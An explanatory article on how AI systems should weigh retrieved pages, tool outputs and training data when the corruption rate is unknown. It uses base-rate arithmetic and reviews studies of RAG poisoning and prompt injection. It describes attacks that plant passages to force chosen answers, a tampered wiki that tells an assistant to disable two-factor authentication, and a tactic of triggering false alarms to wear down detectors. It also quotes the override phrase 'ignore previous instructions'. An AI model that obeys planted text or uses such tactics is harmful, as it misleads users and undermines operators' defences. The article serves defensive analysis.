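# Trusting outside information when the share of corrupted inputs is unknown, shifting or set by an attacker

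## What a trust policy is and why the corruption rate matters

Assistants built on large language models act on a lot of information that neither their makers nor their users wrote, such as web pages, passages from a document store, the output of other programs and text collected for training. Some of it is wrong, and some is deliberately misleading. A trust policy is a rule for deciding whether the system should follow, check or ignore each outside input, or give no answer. An input is corrupted if it is false or manipulated, so that following it does harm. The corruption rate, written ε (epsilon), is the share of inputs that are corrupted. Statisticians call it a base rate, and epidemiologists call it prevalence.

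No single policy is best at every corruption rate. Double-checking every sentence is sensible for unsolicited e-mail but wastes most of the effort on a good encyclopaedia. Developers therefore need some idea of the corruption rate, ε, when they choose a policy, and they usually have a poor one. They tune the policy on labelled examples, called the calibration set. In deployment, labels are mostly missing, and the rate may be very different or even chosen by an attacker.

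### Retrieved pages, tool outputs and training data

In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, a feature that places a machine-written answer above the search results, advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to mix some glue into the sauce. The advice came from a joke posted on the forum Reddit about eleven years earlier. AI Overviews uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using passages fetched for the question. The system followed an input it should have ignored, though nobody had attacked it. A policy strict enough to stop every such joke, for instance by requiring two independent sources, would also block many correct answers about pizza. Whether such a policy is worthwhile depends on how many of the fetched pages are jokes.

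Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, face more deliberate corruption. A web page or e-mail that an agent opens may contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that the model will follow it as an instruction. One defence is a detector, a classifier that scores each tool output for signs of corruption and flags those that score above a threshold. OpenAI runs monitors that help identify prompt injections aimed at its users. It also asks users to approve certain links before ChatGPT visits them, which is a policy of checking.

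A filter on training data has fewer options. It can only keep or drop each document, and it has no user to ask. Its purpose is to stop data poisoning, where someone places content in the training data to change what the finished model does. A mistake may show up only months later, in the model's behaviour.

### What the laboratories' written rules cover

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and each contains a trust policy of sorts. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by their source, from its own root-level rules down through developers and users. Tool messages and quoted or untrusted text rank lowest and have "No Authority", so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them. In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures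 on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page so that it mixes ordinary policy with directives to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The assistant should stop and ask the user to confirm.

A new version replaced that text on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", although third-party manipulation is now a separate risk category. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on commands in *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic's models should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information to weigh, not as orders. Anthropic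 may add more specific guidelines on subjects such as tool integrations.

None of these rules uses an estimate of how often outside content is corrupted. For commands this hardly matters, since a model that never takes orders from tool results doesn't need to know how many of them contain an attack. But a ranking of authority does not settle whether to believe a claim of fact, such as the glue advice, which reached Google's system as a claim about cooking. Nor does it fully settle the wiki case. The user delegated authority to the page, so the assistant has to judge from the contents whether someone has tampered with it, and how suspicious it should be depends on how often that happens.

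### From detection rates to precision

At a given threshold, a detector's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of corrupted inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound inputs it flags. Each rate depends on only one class of input, so neither changes when the proportions of the classes change, as long as the mix of inputs within each class stays the same. Statisticians call a change in the proportions alone label shift.

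Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are in fact corrupted. It tells an operator how far to believe a flag, and it does depend on the proportions. Of all inputs, a share ε × TPR is both corrupted and flagged, while a share (1 − ε) × FPR is sound and flagged anyway. Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds that a flagged input is corrupted = ε / (1 − ε) × TPR / FPR

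The odds of corruption before running the detector are ε / (1 − ε). A flag from the detector multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, TPR / FPR, and the detector affects precision only through this ratio. Precision is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

Take a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, hence a likelihood ratio of 18, and give it 10,000 inputs.

| Corruption rate | Corrupted and flagged | Sound but flagged | Precision | Corrupted share of the unflagged |
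|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 0.01% |

The detector is the same in every row. When half the inputs are corrupted, an operator can discard everything it flags and lose few sound inputs, though nearly one in ten of the inputs that pass is still corrupted. At a corruption rate of 2%, the same rule discards almost three sound inputs for each corrupted one. That may still be worthwhile if a corrupted input does enough damage, but the operator tuned the rule for a different tradeoff. With this detector, a flagged input is more likely to be sound than corrupted when the corruption rate is below 1 in 19, or about 5%.

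People are bad at doing this calculation in their heads. Stallings (2014), in *The Base Rate Fallacy*, describes a problem that a researcher gave to a group that included many physicians. A test gives the right result for 87% of the sick and 87% of the healthy, and 1% of the population has the disease. The researcher asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive is healthy. Most answered 13%, but the right answer is 94%. Ignoring how common the disease is when making this estimate is called the base-rate fallacy. Raising the test's accuracy to 99.9% for both the sick and the healthy lowers the probability to 9%, but if the disease is also rarer, at one person in 10,000, the probability is 91%.

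### Axelsson on intrusion detection

Computer security faced this problem long before language models. An intrusion detection system reads a network's activity logs and raises an alarm when something looks like a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms limit these systems more than any inability to recognise attacks. In the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared the argument with published test results.

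He imagined an installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, producing about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are hostile, so ε is 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000. On an average day it then raises two real alarms and one false one, so its precision is about 66%. If the TPR drops to 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, precision falls only to 58%. But if the FPR rises to 1 in 1,000, there are a hundred false alarms a day and precision is about 2%, even with perfect detection. Raising the TPR from 70% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 1.4, while cutting the FPR can multiply them by ten or a hundred.

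When the detector raised no alarm, there was nearly always no intrusion. Intrusions were so rare that this would have been true whatever the TPR.

How precise alarms need to be depends on the person who answers them. In Axelsson's scenario, that is a single security officer with other duties. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships. These suggested to him that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes a family of "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals, which are trust policies.

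Several detectors in the published tests had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than Axelsson's requirement allowed. He estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. A few detectors came close to meeting the requirement, including the best performer in an evaluation that Lincoln Labs ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Axelsson left open whether those results would hold in real use.

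The argument's weak point is its input probabilities, which Axelsson called subjective and wanted replaced with measurements. But his conclusion holds even if they are fairly far off. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would still make five out of six alarms false. He also acknowledged choosing the unit of counting, and that choice matters just as much for an agent. If an agent reads fifty tool outputs in every task and one of them always carries an injection, the corruption rate is 2% per output and 100% per task.

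### Why the rate in testing differs from the rate in use

The experimenters in the DARPA evaluation simulated a network, modelled its traffic on that of a large Air Force base and a research institute, and inserted the attacks themselves. Anyone who wants to measure a TPR has to do something similar, because at Axelsson's assumed rate, collecting 100 attacks from real traffic would mean labelling five million events. Even 100 attacks would leave a standard error of three percentage points on a TPR of 90%. Developers therefore write or gather attacks and mix them with sound inputs, sometimes in equal parts. This is reasonable for estimating the TPR, but it is a mistake to expect the precision measured on such a set, or the threshold that gives the fewest errors on it, to hold in deployment.

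A calibration set full of attacks may also contain too few sound inputs to estimate the FPR well. If a detector raises no false alarms on n sound inputs, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is roughly 3/n. For a set of 10,000 inputs, half of them sound, that limit is 0.06%, sixty times the rate Axelsson required. Even a perfect score on such a set therefore cannot show that the detector is good enough for rare attacks.

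The TPR and FPR also do not always carry over. In the DARPA evaluation, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems, while false alarms did not increase. Axelsson suspected that this happened because the experimenters had varied the attacks between training and test but not the background traffic.

The corruption rate of a deployed system changes with the mix of its inputs. Suppose an office assistant draws 90% of its inputs from the company's own files, where 1 in 10,000 is corrupted, and 10% from the open web, where 1 in 100 is. Overall, ε is about 0.11%. If staff start asking more questions about outside suppliers and the web's share grows to 30%, ε nearly triples to 0.31%, even though the files and web pages themselves haven't changed.

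The operator's choice of sources also affects the corruption rate. Restricting a search to a vetted list will usually lower the rate, and fetching twenty passages instead of five may raise it if the lower-ranked pages are worse. Vetting also becomes outdated. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Model Spec that a user may delegate authority to a web page that an adversary has corrupted since the user last looked at it.

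Attackers are harder to allow for because they respond to the policy itself. They plant more text where systems follow it and less where they gain nothing, so a low measured rate partly reflects how well the policy was working and may rise if the policy is relaxed. They can also concentrate on one question, so that nearly every page fetched for it is corrupted while the average rate across all questions barely changes. Attackers can exploit operators' fatigue with false alarms too. Axelsson repeats old advice about burglar alarms, that an intruder should try them during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and likely to be lax. Similarly, an attacker facing a detector that screens tool outputs could scatter harmless text resembling an injection over many pages, wait until false alarms lead the operator to raise the detector's threshold, and then plant a real injection.

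## Deriving the rule when the corruption rate is known

If the operator knows ε, the best policy follows from the costs. Take ignoring an input as the baseline. Following a sound input then brings some gain G, and following a corrupted one does some harm H. If q is the probability that this particular input is sound, following it is worth qG − (1 − q)H on average, which is positive when

q / (1 − q) > H / G

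So the system should follow an input when the odds that it is sound exceed the ratio of harm to gain. If following a tampered page does ten times as much harm as following a sound one does good, the odds must be better than ten to one, which means that q, the probability that the page is sound, must be above about 91%.

The corruption rate enters through q. The odds that an input is sound start at (1 − ε)/ε, and evidence multiplies them by a likelihood ratio L, as in the previous section but with the probability for sound inputs on top. Putting this into the inequality gives

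follow if L > (H / G) × ε / (1 − ε)

The right-hand side is the threshold the evidence must exceed, and it rises with ε. If the harm stays at ten times the gain, a corruption rate of 0.1% gives a threshold of about 0.01, so the system should follow the input unless the evidence favours corruption by about 100 to 1. At 2%, evidence favouring corruption by 5 to 1 is enough to reject the input. At 20%, the threshold is 2.5, so the system should reject an input even when the evidence favours neither side.

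The detector from the previous section, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, can return only two results, a flag (L = 1/18) or no flag (L = 9.5). With the same costs, the system should follow every input when ε is below 0.55%, ignore only flagged inputs when ε is between 0.55% and 49%, and ignore all inputs when ε is above 49%.

The same rule can include checking. Suppose a check always reveals the truth but lowers the payoff by K. Checking is better than following when the expected harm, (1 − q)H, is larger than K, and better than ignoring when the expected gain, qG, is larger than K. The system should therefore check when q is between K/G and 1 − K/H. If G is 1, H is 10 and K is 0.2, the range is 20% to 98%, which is why asking the user is so often the right choice when a mistake would do a lot of harm.

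### When to give no answer

C. K. Chow derived the equivalent rule for pattern recognition in 1970, with declining to answer as the third option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes, with a loss of 1 for a mistake and c for declining. The classifier gives the positive label if its probability is above 1 − c, the negative label if that probability is below c, and no answer in between.

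A common scoring scheme gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the system should answer only when p is above 1/2. The general formula in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the same threshold. If a wrong answer scored −4 instead of −1, the threshold would be 4/5.

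The 2018 paper objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The 2020 paper partly answers this by pointing out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. At c = 0.2, for example, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps less when ε changes, because a new rate shifts all the probabilities, and a rough estimate that was safely on one side of the threshold may no longer be.

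### A running example

Suppose an assistant answers each question with the help of one retrieved passage. A sound passage gives the right answer, and a corrupted one gives a wrong answer. The assistant's own knowledge is right 60% of the time, whether or not the passage is corrupted. A detector flags 80% of corrupted passages and 10% of sound ones. Three policies are worth comparing, using scores of +1, −1 and 0.

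"Always follow" is right with probability 1 − ε, so it scores 1 − 2ε. "Own knowledge" scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 at every ε. "Follow unless flagged, then use own knowledge" scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 on a sound passage and 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.04 on a corrupted one. Weighting these by 1 − ε and ε gives 0.92 − 0.96ε.

| Corruption rate | Always follow | Follow unless flagged | Own knowledge |
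|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | **0.96** | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.60 | **0.73** | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.00 | **0.44** | 0.20 |
| 90% | −0.80 | 0.06 | **0.20** |

The best policy changes where two scores are equal, at ε = 1/13 (about 7.7%) and ε = 3/4. The cost rule gives the same two points. Compared with using its own knowledge, the assistant gains 0.8 by following a sound passage and loses 1.2 by following a corrupted one, so it should follow a passage only if the odds that it is sound are better than 1.5 to 1. A flagged passage meets that standard only if ε is below 1/13, and an unflagged one only if ε is below 3/4.

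A developer who tunes this assistant on a calibration set in which half the passages are corrupted will choose to use the detector. If only 2% of passages are corrupted in deployment, the assistant will score 0.06 points lower per question than if it ignored the detector.

The switching points also depend on how much the assistant knows. If its own knowledge were right 90% of the time, the points would fall to 1.4% and 33%, and some sources worth following for the weaker assistant would make the stronger one worse. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports this pattern in more than ten million trials on twelve models, where identical evidence improved weak models and harmed strong ones. An assistant right only 45% of the time would score −0.1 on its own knowledge, so it should give no answer in cases where the assistant in the example relies on memory.

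### Fixed policies as straight lines

All three scores in the example are straight lines in ε. The same is true of any fixed policy, meaning one that does not take ε as an input. Let S(sound) be its average score on sound inputs and S(corrupted) its average score on corrupted ones. Under label shift neither average changes with the rate, so the overall score is

S(ε) = (1 − ε) × S(sound) + ε × S(corrupted)

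Let S*(ε) be the best score that any policy can reach at ε, which is the maximum of all the lines. S* is convex, meaning it never rises above a straight line between two of its points. This is because, if ε lies between two rates a and b, the score of the best policy at ε is a weighted average of that same policy's scores at a and b, which are no higher than S*(a) and S*(b). In the running example, S* consists of three straight pieces joined at 7.7% and 75%. If the detector gives a continuous output, the operator can adjust the threshold slightly as ε changes, and S* becomes a curve.

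Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, proved for retrieval-augmented generation that a fixed policy that is best at one corruption rate but not at another must do worse than a policy that knows the rate. Better engineering can improve the fixed policy's performance, but that performance still changes linearly with the corruption rate.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, ran debates on ClashEval, a benchmark that pairs questions with documents, many of them altered to give a wrong answer. One model defended the document's answer, another defended the answer from memory, and a judge decided. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, a single round gave 62% accuracy on original documents and 50% on altered ones. Five rounds gave 99% on original documents and 25% on altered ones. The longer debate is more accurate overall when fewer than about 59% of the documents are altered,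 so it is better in most settings even though it halves accuracy on altered documents.

Zhou and colleagues' own method adds a measure of the model's confidence. On GPT-4o it reached an overall accuracy of 74.6%, against 70.8% for ordinary prompting with a few examples. But this average gives original and altered documents equal weight. Ordinary prompting is more accurate, based on the published accuracies, when fewer than about 28% of the documents are altered.

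### Why the size of a disagreement does not show who is right

One could try to avoid ε by setting the level of trust separately for each case, as a method called AdaCAD does. It compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the retrieved context, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that don't overlap. The larger the divergence, the more AdaCAD amplifies the context, on the reasoning that a large divergence means the context contains something the model lacked.

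A divergence between the model and the context could mean that either one is wrong. Two thermometers that read 15 and 25 degrees are ten degrees apart whichever of them is broken. The divergence is also symmetric, so it has the same value whether the context is right and the model wrong or the reverse. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

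Pham Van and Tran proved that if the size of the disagreement is independent of which source is right, no rule that uses that size can beat the best rule that ignores it. The best rule treats every conflict the same way, by always siding with the context, always siding with memory, or always declining. Where the context is usually wrong, amplifying it more as the disagreement grows does the most damage in the largest disagreements.

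The theorem depends on this independence, which symmetry alone does not guarantee. For example, a model might be more confident when it is right, which would tend to make the divergences larger in those cases. The premise therefore needs testing on data, and Pham Van and Tran's GRACE benchmark makes that possible.

### Correcting for a known new rate

A classifier tuned at one rate can still serve at another, provided that the operator knows both. Let π = 1 − ε be the share of sound inputs in deployment and π₀ the share in the calibration set. If P is the classifier's probability that an input is sound, the corrected probability P′ is given by

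logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

where the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The formula is Bayes' rule applied twice. The odds in the calibration set are π₀/(1 − π₀) times a likelihood ratio, and the odds in deployment are π/(1 − π) times the same likelihood ratio, which drops out when one divides the two.

Suppose a classifier tuned on equal parts of sound and corrupted inputs gives a page a 20% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 4. In a deployment where 2% of inputs are corrupted, the prior odds are 49 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 12.25 to 1, a probability of 92%, so the operator would have rejected a page that is probably sound. If 90% of inputs are corrupted, the same page has less than a 3% chance of being sound.

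The correction is exact if P was accurate at the old rate and only the rate has changed. If either condition fails, it still moves every probability in the right direction, but may move it by the wrong amount. It also needs a value for π, and a later section covers how to estimate one from unlabelled inputs.

### The GRACE experiments

GRACE, which Pham Van and Tran used in October 2026, holds a question fixed and changes only the retrieved context. The questions come from an existing collection, and the contexts are sets of facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each question appears with four contexts: one with the right facts, one missing a fact needed for the answer, one with that fact replaced by a false one, and one with both the true and the false fact. Because the model's knowledge is the same in all four, any difference in score is due to the context. The score is the percentage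 of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as 0.

The main experiments used 675 questions, or 2,700 records, and two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Neither source was reliable. Without any context, Qwen answered 43% of the questions correctly and 45% wrongly. Pham Van and Tran tested thirteen methods, four of them on Llama only. The table gives the methods' scores with right facts and with a false one. The last row is for the system that Pham Van and Tran built.

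| Method | How it treats the context | Qwen: right / false | Llama: right / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-only reader | Uses nothing else | 71 / −67 | 53 / −19 |
| Plain reader | May use both sources, in one call | 71 / −64 | 56 / −19 |
| FaithfulRAG | Finds conflicts, then answers from the context | 71 / −74 | 61 / −66 |
| TruthfulRAG | Filters conflicting facts within the context | 68 / −71 | 58 / −58 |
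| Self-Route | Uses memory only if the context is silent | 67 / −61 | 64 / −58 |
| InstructRAG | Has the model write out its reasons | 64 / −59 | 61 / −46 |
| USC | Picks the most consistent of several answers | 72 / −57 | 62 / −36 |
| CAD | Amplifies the context by a fixed amount | – | 60 / −46 |
| AdaCAD | Amplifies it by the divergence | – | 67 / −62 |
| CK-PLUG | Weights it by the model's uncertainty | – | 53 / −41 |
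| TCR | Weights it by a trained preference | – | 57 / −42 |
| Astute RAG | Starts from memory | 40 / −8 | 22 / −9 |
| GenRead | Ignores it | 1 / −2 | −6 / −6 |
| Pham Van and Tran's system, π = 0.25 | Weighs both sources | 64 / 18 | 58 / −4 |

None of the thirteen methods does well in both columns. Each method's two scores determine a line that gives its score at any corruption rate, so the table also shows when a method beats the plain reader. On Llama, AdaCAD has the best score when the facts are right, but it beats the plain reader only when fewer than about 21% of contexts contain the false fact.

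The measurements support the explanation of AdaCAD's failure. On Llama, AdaCAD's weight was somewhat higher for a false context than for the right version of the same question, so the divergence is a weak sign that something is wrong. But among false contexts, the average weight was 0.345 when the model was right on its own and 0.343 when it was not. On Qwen, both averages were 0.169. Pham Van and Tran also looked at 267 false contexts where Llama was right on its own. The plain reader gave a wrong answer to 20% of them and mostly declined to answer the rest. AdaCAD was wrong on 70%. Each was right on only 12 or 13%, so amplification replaced refusals with wrong answers and did not recover correct ones. The weights above are from the first word of the answer. Averaged over the whole answer, the weights no longer predicted where AdaCAD did worst, though they were still no higher when the model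 was right on its own.

Pham Van and Tran's system first asks the model six times to write a note on what it already knows about the question. A small trained network estimates how reliable each note is. The model then reports separately what the context contains and what the model already knows, and a classifier called the selector estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right. The selector learned from data in which one context in four was right, so π₀ is 0.25. The operator states π, and the system applies the log-odds correction to answers from the context. It answers only if the best candidate's probability is above 1/2.

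To test the claim about lines, Pham Van and Tran mixed correct and false contexts in different proportions and told the system the actual proportions. For each mixture, they compared the system with the fixed method that did best on that mixture.

| Share of false contexts | Lead on Qwen | Best fixed method | Lead on Llama | Best fixed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25.7 | GenRead | 10.7 | Astute RAG |
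| 75% | 25.8 | Astute RAG | 11.7 | Plain reader |
| 50% | 21.3 | Astute RAG | 4.4 | Plain reader |
| 25% | 11.4 | USC | 4.1* | USC |
| 1% | 1.5* | USC | 0.7* | AdaCAD |

(* The 95% interval includes zero.)

The best fixed method changes with the corruption rate, as the theory predicts. The lead disappears when nearly all contexts are correct and following them is already the best policy.

However, most of the lead comes from the notes. Without them, the system scored 23.6 on Qwen over all four versions, about the same as the plain reader's 22.6, while the full system scored 45.3. The stated π had less effect on that total, which stayed between 43 and 45 for any π from 0.1 to 0.5. It matters more at the ends of its range. On Qwen, a π of 0.99 raised the score on right contexts from 64 to 73 but lowered it on false ones from 18 to −64. By these figures, that setting is better when fewer than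 about 10% of contexts are false, not far from the first switching point in the running example.

### Tests on other data

Pham Van and Tran developed their system on GRACE, so they also tested it on two other collections after writing down their hypotheses and freezing the code. In ClashEval, 89% of the 10,942 records contain an altered document. With π set to 0.25 in advance, the system beat ten of eleven methods on Qwen by 13 to 33 points and tied with the eleventh, Astute RAG, which treats every document as suspect.

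On Llama, the system scored −29.1, which was 11 points better than the plain reader and 12 better than CK-PLUG. GenRead scored higher, at −9.5, without reading the documents, mostly by declining to answer. Ignoring the documents is a good policy when nine in ten are altered, but GenRead was 54 points behind on the unaltered ones. The system beat the plain reader on Llama only when more than about 60% of the documents were altered.

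A calibrated selector would have declined more often. On Llama, this selector assigned its answers an average 49% probability of being right, but only 18% were. Setting π to the true share only reduced the average calibration error from 0.35 to 0.31, because the type of data had changed as well as the rate. The selector had learned from database facts, while ClashEval consists of prose with numbers, names and dates altered by varying amounts.

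The gains disappeared on the other collection, which had 1,000 yes-or-no questions on housing law. Qwen answered 60% of them wrongly from its own knowledge. The system scored 2.0 at the registered π, against 11.4 for the plain reader. Raising π to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8, so a poor choice of prior explains much but not all of the shortfall. The Llama result provides little evidence because the prompt, written for questions about entities, almost never produced a yes or no.

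An earlier version had already failed a registered test on comparison and counting questions. Its selector had learned on simpler questions that the last item in a note is often the answer. It picked the last item on 493 of the new questions and was right on 15% of those. Together, the tests support the theory more firmly than the system. Knowing π helps when the probabilities it corrects are roughly accurate, and on new material they often were not.

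### How language models respond to stated reliability

An operator could also skip the arithmetic, tell the model how reliable a source is, and leave the weighing to it. Kawada and Kellis give the standard against which to judge the result. If a source is right with probability r, and its errors fall evenly on the other options, its answer should shift the log-odds by

log(r / (1 − r)) + log(number of options − 1)

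With four options, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that its answer is correct by 27. A source that is right 25% of the time is no more accurate than chance, so its answer should leave the odds unchanged. If a source is always wrong, its answer should be ruled out.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested small models on multiple-choice questions with an added hint. Models from the Qwen and Gemma families moved clearly towards the hinted answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25%, or even 0%. They did move away from X when the hint was "the answer is not (X)", so they could use negative information in that form. A hint credited to the user's dog had about as much effect as one credited to a friend.

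These models have only a few billion parameters, and larger ones do not all behave alike. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tells models that the source of a wrong hint is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Across these rates, its measure of deference went from 1.3% to 8.8% to 58.6% for the tested Gemma model and from 2.6% to 2.1% to 20.3% for Claude, but hardly changed for GPT-5.4. Following a source described as 90% reliable is not necessarily a mistake, so these figures show only that models differ in how much they use a stated rate.

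Kawada and Kellis also found that models adopted a wrong answer more readily if they were already inclined to give it. For example, a model asked for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, is more likely to accept a calculator's answer of 137 if the model was already prone to that mistake. A single reliability figure cannot fix this problem. If a source tends to make the same mistakes as the model, agreement between them is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

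### Training models to be selective

Developers can instead train a model to use good guidance and resist bad guidance. The model then learns a policy suited to the corruption rate in its training examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show the extreme case in *Thinking Outside the Box*. They gave models step-by-step plans for solving a task, some helpful and some misleading, but trained only on the misleading ones. At a corruption rate of 100%, ignoring every plan scores as well on the training objective as judging each plan on its merits.

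Before training, a good plan raised Qwen3-4B's score on competition mathematics by 13.3 points and a bad one lowered it by 20.0. After supervised training on correct solutions, a bad plan lowered the score by only 6.7 points, but a good plan now lowered it too, by 3.3. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers by any route, good plans raised the score by 6.7 points and bad ones lowered it by 16.7. The test has 30 problems, so 3.3 points is a single problem. Supervised training also reduced the benefit of good plans on an online shopping task, though less sharply, from 10.4 to 2.8 points, where it stayed.

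Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) compared training mixes more directly in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. They trained models to prefer a correct response over one that followed a misleading hint. They trained one version only on prompts with misleading hints, and another on equal shares of prompts with misleading context, correct context, irrelevant context and no added context.

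| Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy with misleading context | Accuracy with correct context |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 78.5% |
| Trained on misleading context only | 63.3% | 56.4% |
| Trained on the balanced mix | 63.1% | 80.0% |

Training on misleading context alone made this model less likely to rely on any context, even when it was correct. This training is better than none only if more than about 71% of hints are misleading. Training on a balanced mix gave nearly the same resistance to misleading hints without lowering accuracy when the context was correct, so it improved the model's ability to tell good hints from bad. On Qwen3-4B the difference was much smaller, 95.4% against 98.1% accuracy with correct context. The training method also matters, since ordinary supervised training on the same balanced prompts lowered Llama's accuracy with correct context to 73.5%.

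Neither group varied the share of misleading examples in steps, so no one has yet measured how closely a trained model's policy follows its training mix. Such a model also has no π for the operator to set. When the rate changes in deployment, a developer can correct a classifier's probabilities with one addition, but adapting a policy stored in a model's weights requires retraining or a separate component that outputs probabilities.

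## Measuring how often inputs are corrupted

An operator who needs a value for ε can measure it or use someone else's measurement, but first has to decide what to count. The same attack can give a tiny rate per document in a database and a rate near 100% per passage retrieved for one question. The most useful unit is the item the trust policy is applied to. In the running example, that was one retrieved passage per question. For a filter on training data it is a document, and for a rule on approving payments it is a payment.

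### Planted texts in a retrieval database

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how far such rates can diverge. They took 100 factual questions from each of three public collections, chose a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question in a database of millions. The retriever turns the question and every text into vectors, then passes the five texts closest to the question to the language model. A planted text has to rank among those five and lead the model to the wrong answer. GPT-4 wrote a short passage to mislead the model, for example about Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI, and the attackers copied the question in front of it so that it would be retrieved. They did not need to see the database, the retriever or the model under attack.

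| Question collection | Texts in the database | Planted share of the database, per question | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Answers the attacker chose (PaLM 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1.9 per million | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 1.0 per million | 100% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.6 per million | 89% | 91% |

Without the attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of these questions correctly. On Natural Questions, planted text's share of what the model reads is about 500,000 times its share of the database.

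Even the share of retrieved passages that an attacker planted can be a poor guide to harm. When Zou and colleagues planted only copies of the question, the copies made up all of the retrieved passages but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. When they planted false passages without the question attached, those made up 48% of the retrieved passages and produced the attacker's answer 69% of the time.

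Averaging over all users hides such an attack. If one in 100,000 questions users ask is targeted, only about one in 100,000 retrieved passages is planted.

The attack was less reliable in later experiments. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated it with GPT-4o-mini because PaLM 2 was no longer available. They also added more correct texts on each question to the databases. For comparison, they ran a variant of CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that needs only one planted text per question.

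| Natural Questions database | Zou and colleagues' attack: planted share of passages | Success | CorruptRAG: planted share of passages | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| More correct texts | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| Many more correct texts | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

In the original database, most questions retrieve only one correct text, so the planted texts compete with few correct ones. On the open web, popular subjects are probably more like the enlarged databases, and obscure subjects more like the original. The two attacks' success rates also differ greatly at similar shares of planted passages, so an operator cannot infer the success rate from the share, or the share from the success rate, without knowing the attack.

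Attackers can succeed with fewer texts. *ToxicRAG* (2026) plants one document per question, which presents the false answer as a recent update. It mentions the old answer, gives a made-up reason for the change and cites supposed authorities. If the model reads five passages, at most 20% of them are planted. The tests covered only 100 questions per collection and models of four to eight billion parameters, and did not use full databases. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) used the full Wikipedia databases, and still used Zou and colleagues' attack as its main comparison.

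These experiments measure what happens once somebody attacks. They provide no estimate of how often anybody does.

### Prompt injections on the public web

The best available count of real cases is for prompt injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and found 27,860 matches. The URLs came from about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two reviewers then grouped similar matches and judged whether the text was an instruction to a machine or only discussed one. They accepted matches in HTTP headers, the technical fields a server sends with a page, without this check.

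Only 12,075 matches (43%) were genuine injections. They were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 per million pages and 11 per million hosts. The search also matched 10,674 pages that contained no injection, a false positive rate of about 9 per million. That rate is slightly lower than the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson's scenario required, yet more than half the matched pages contained no injection.

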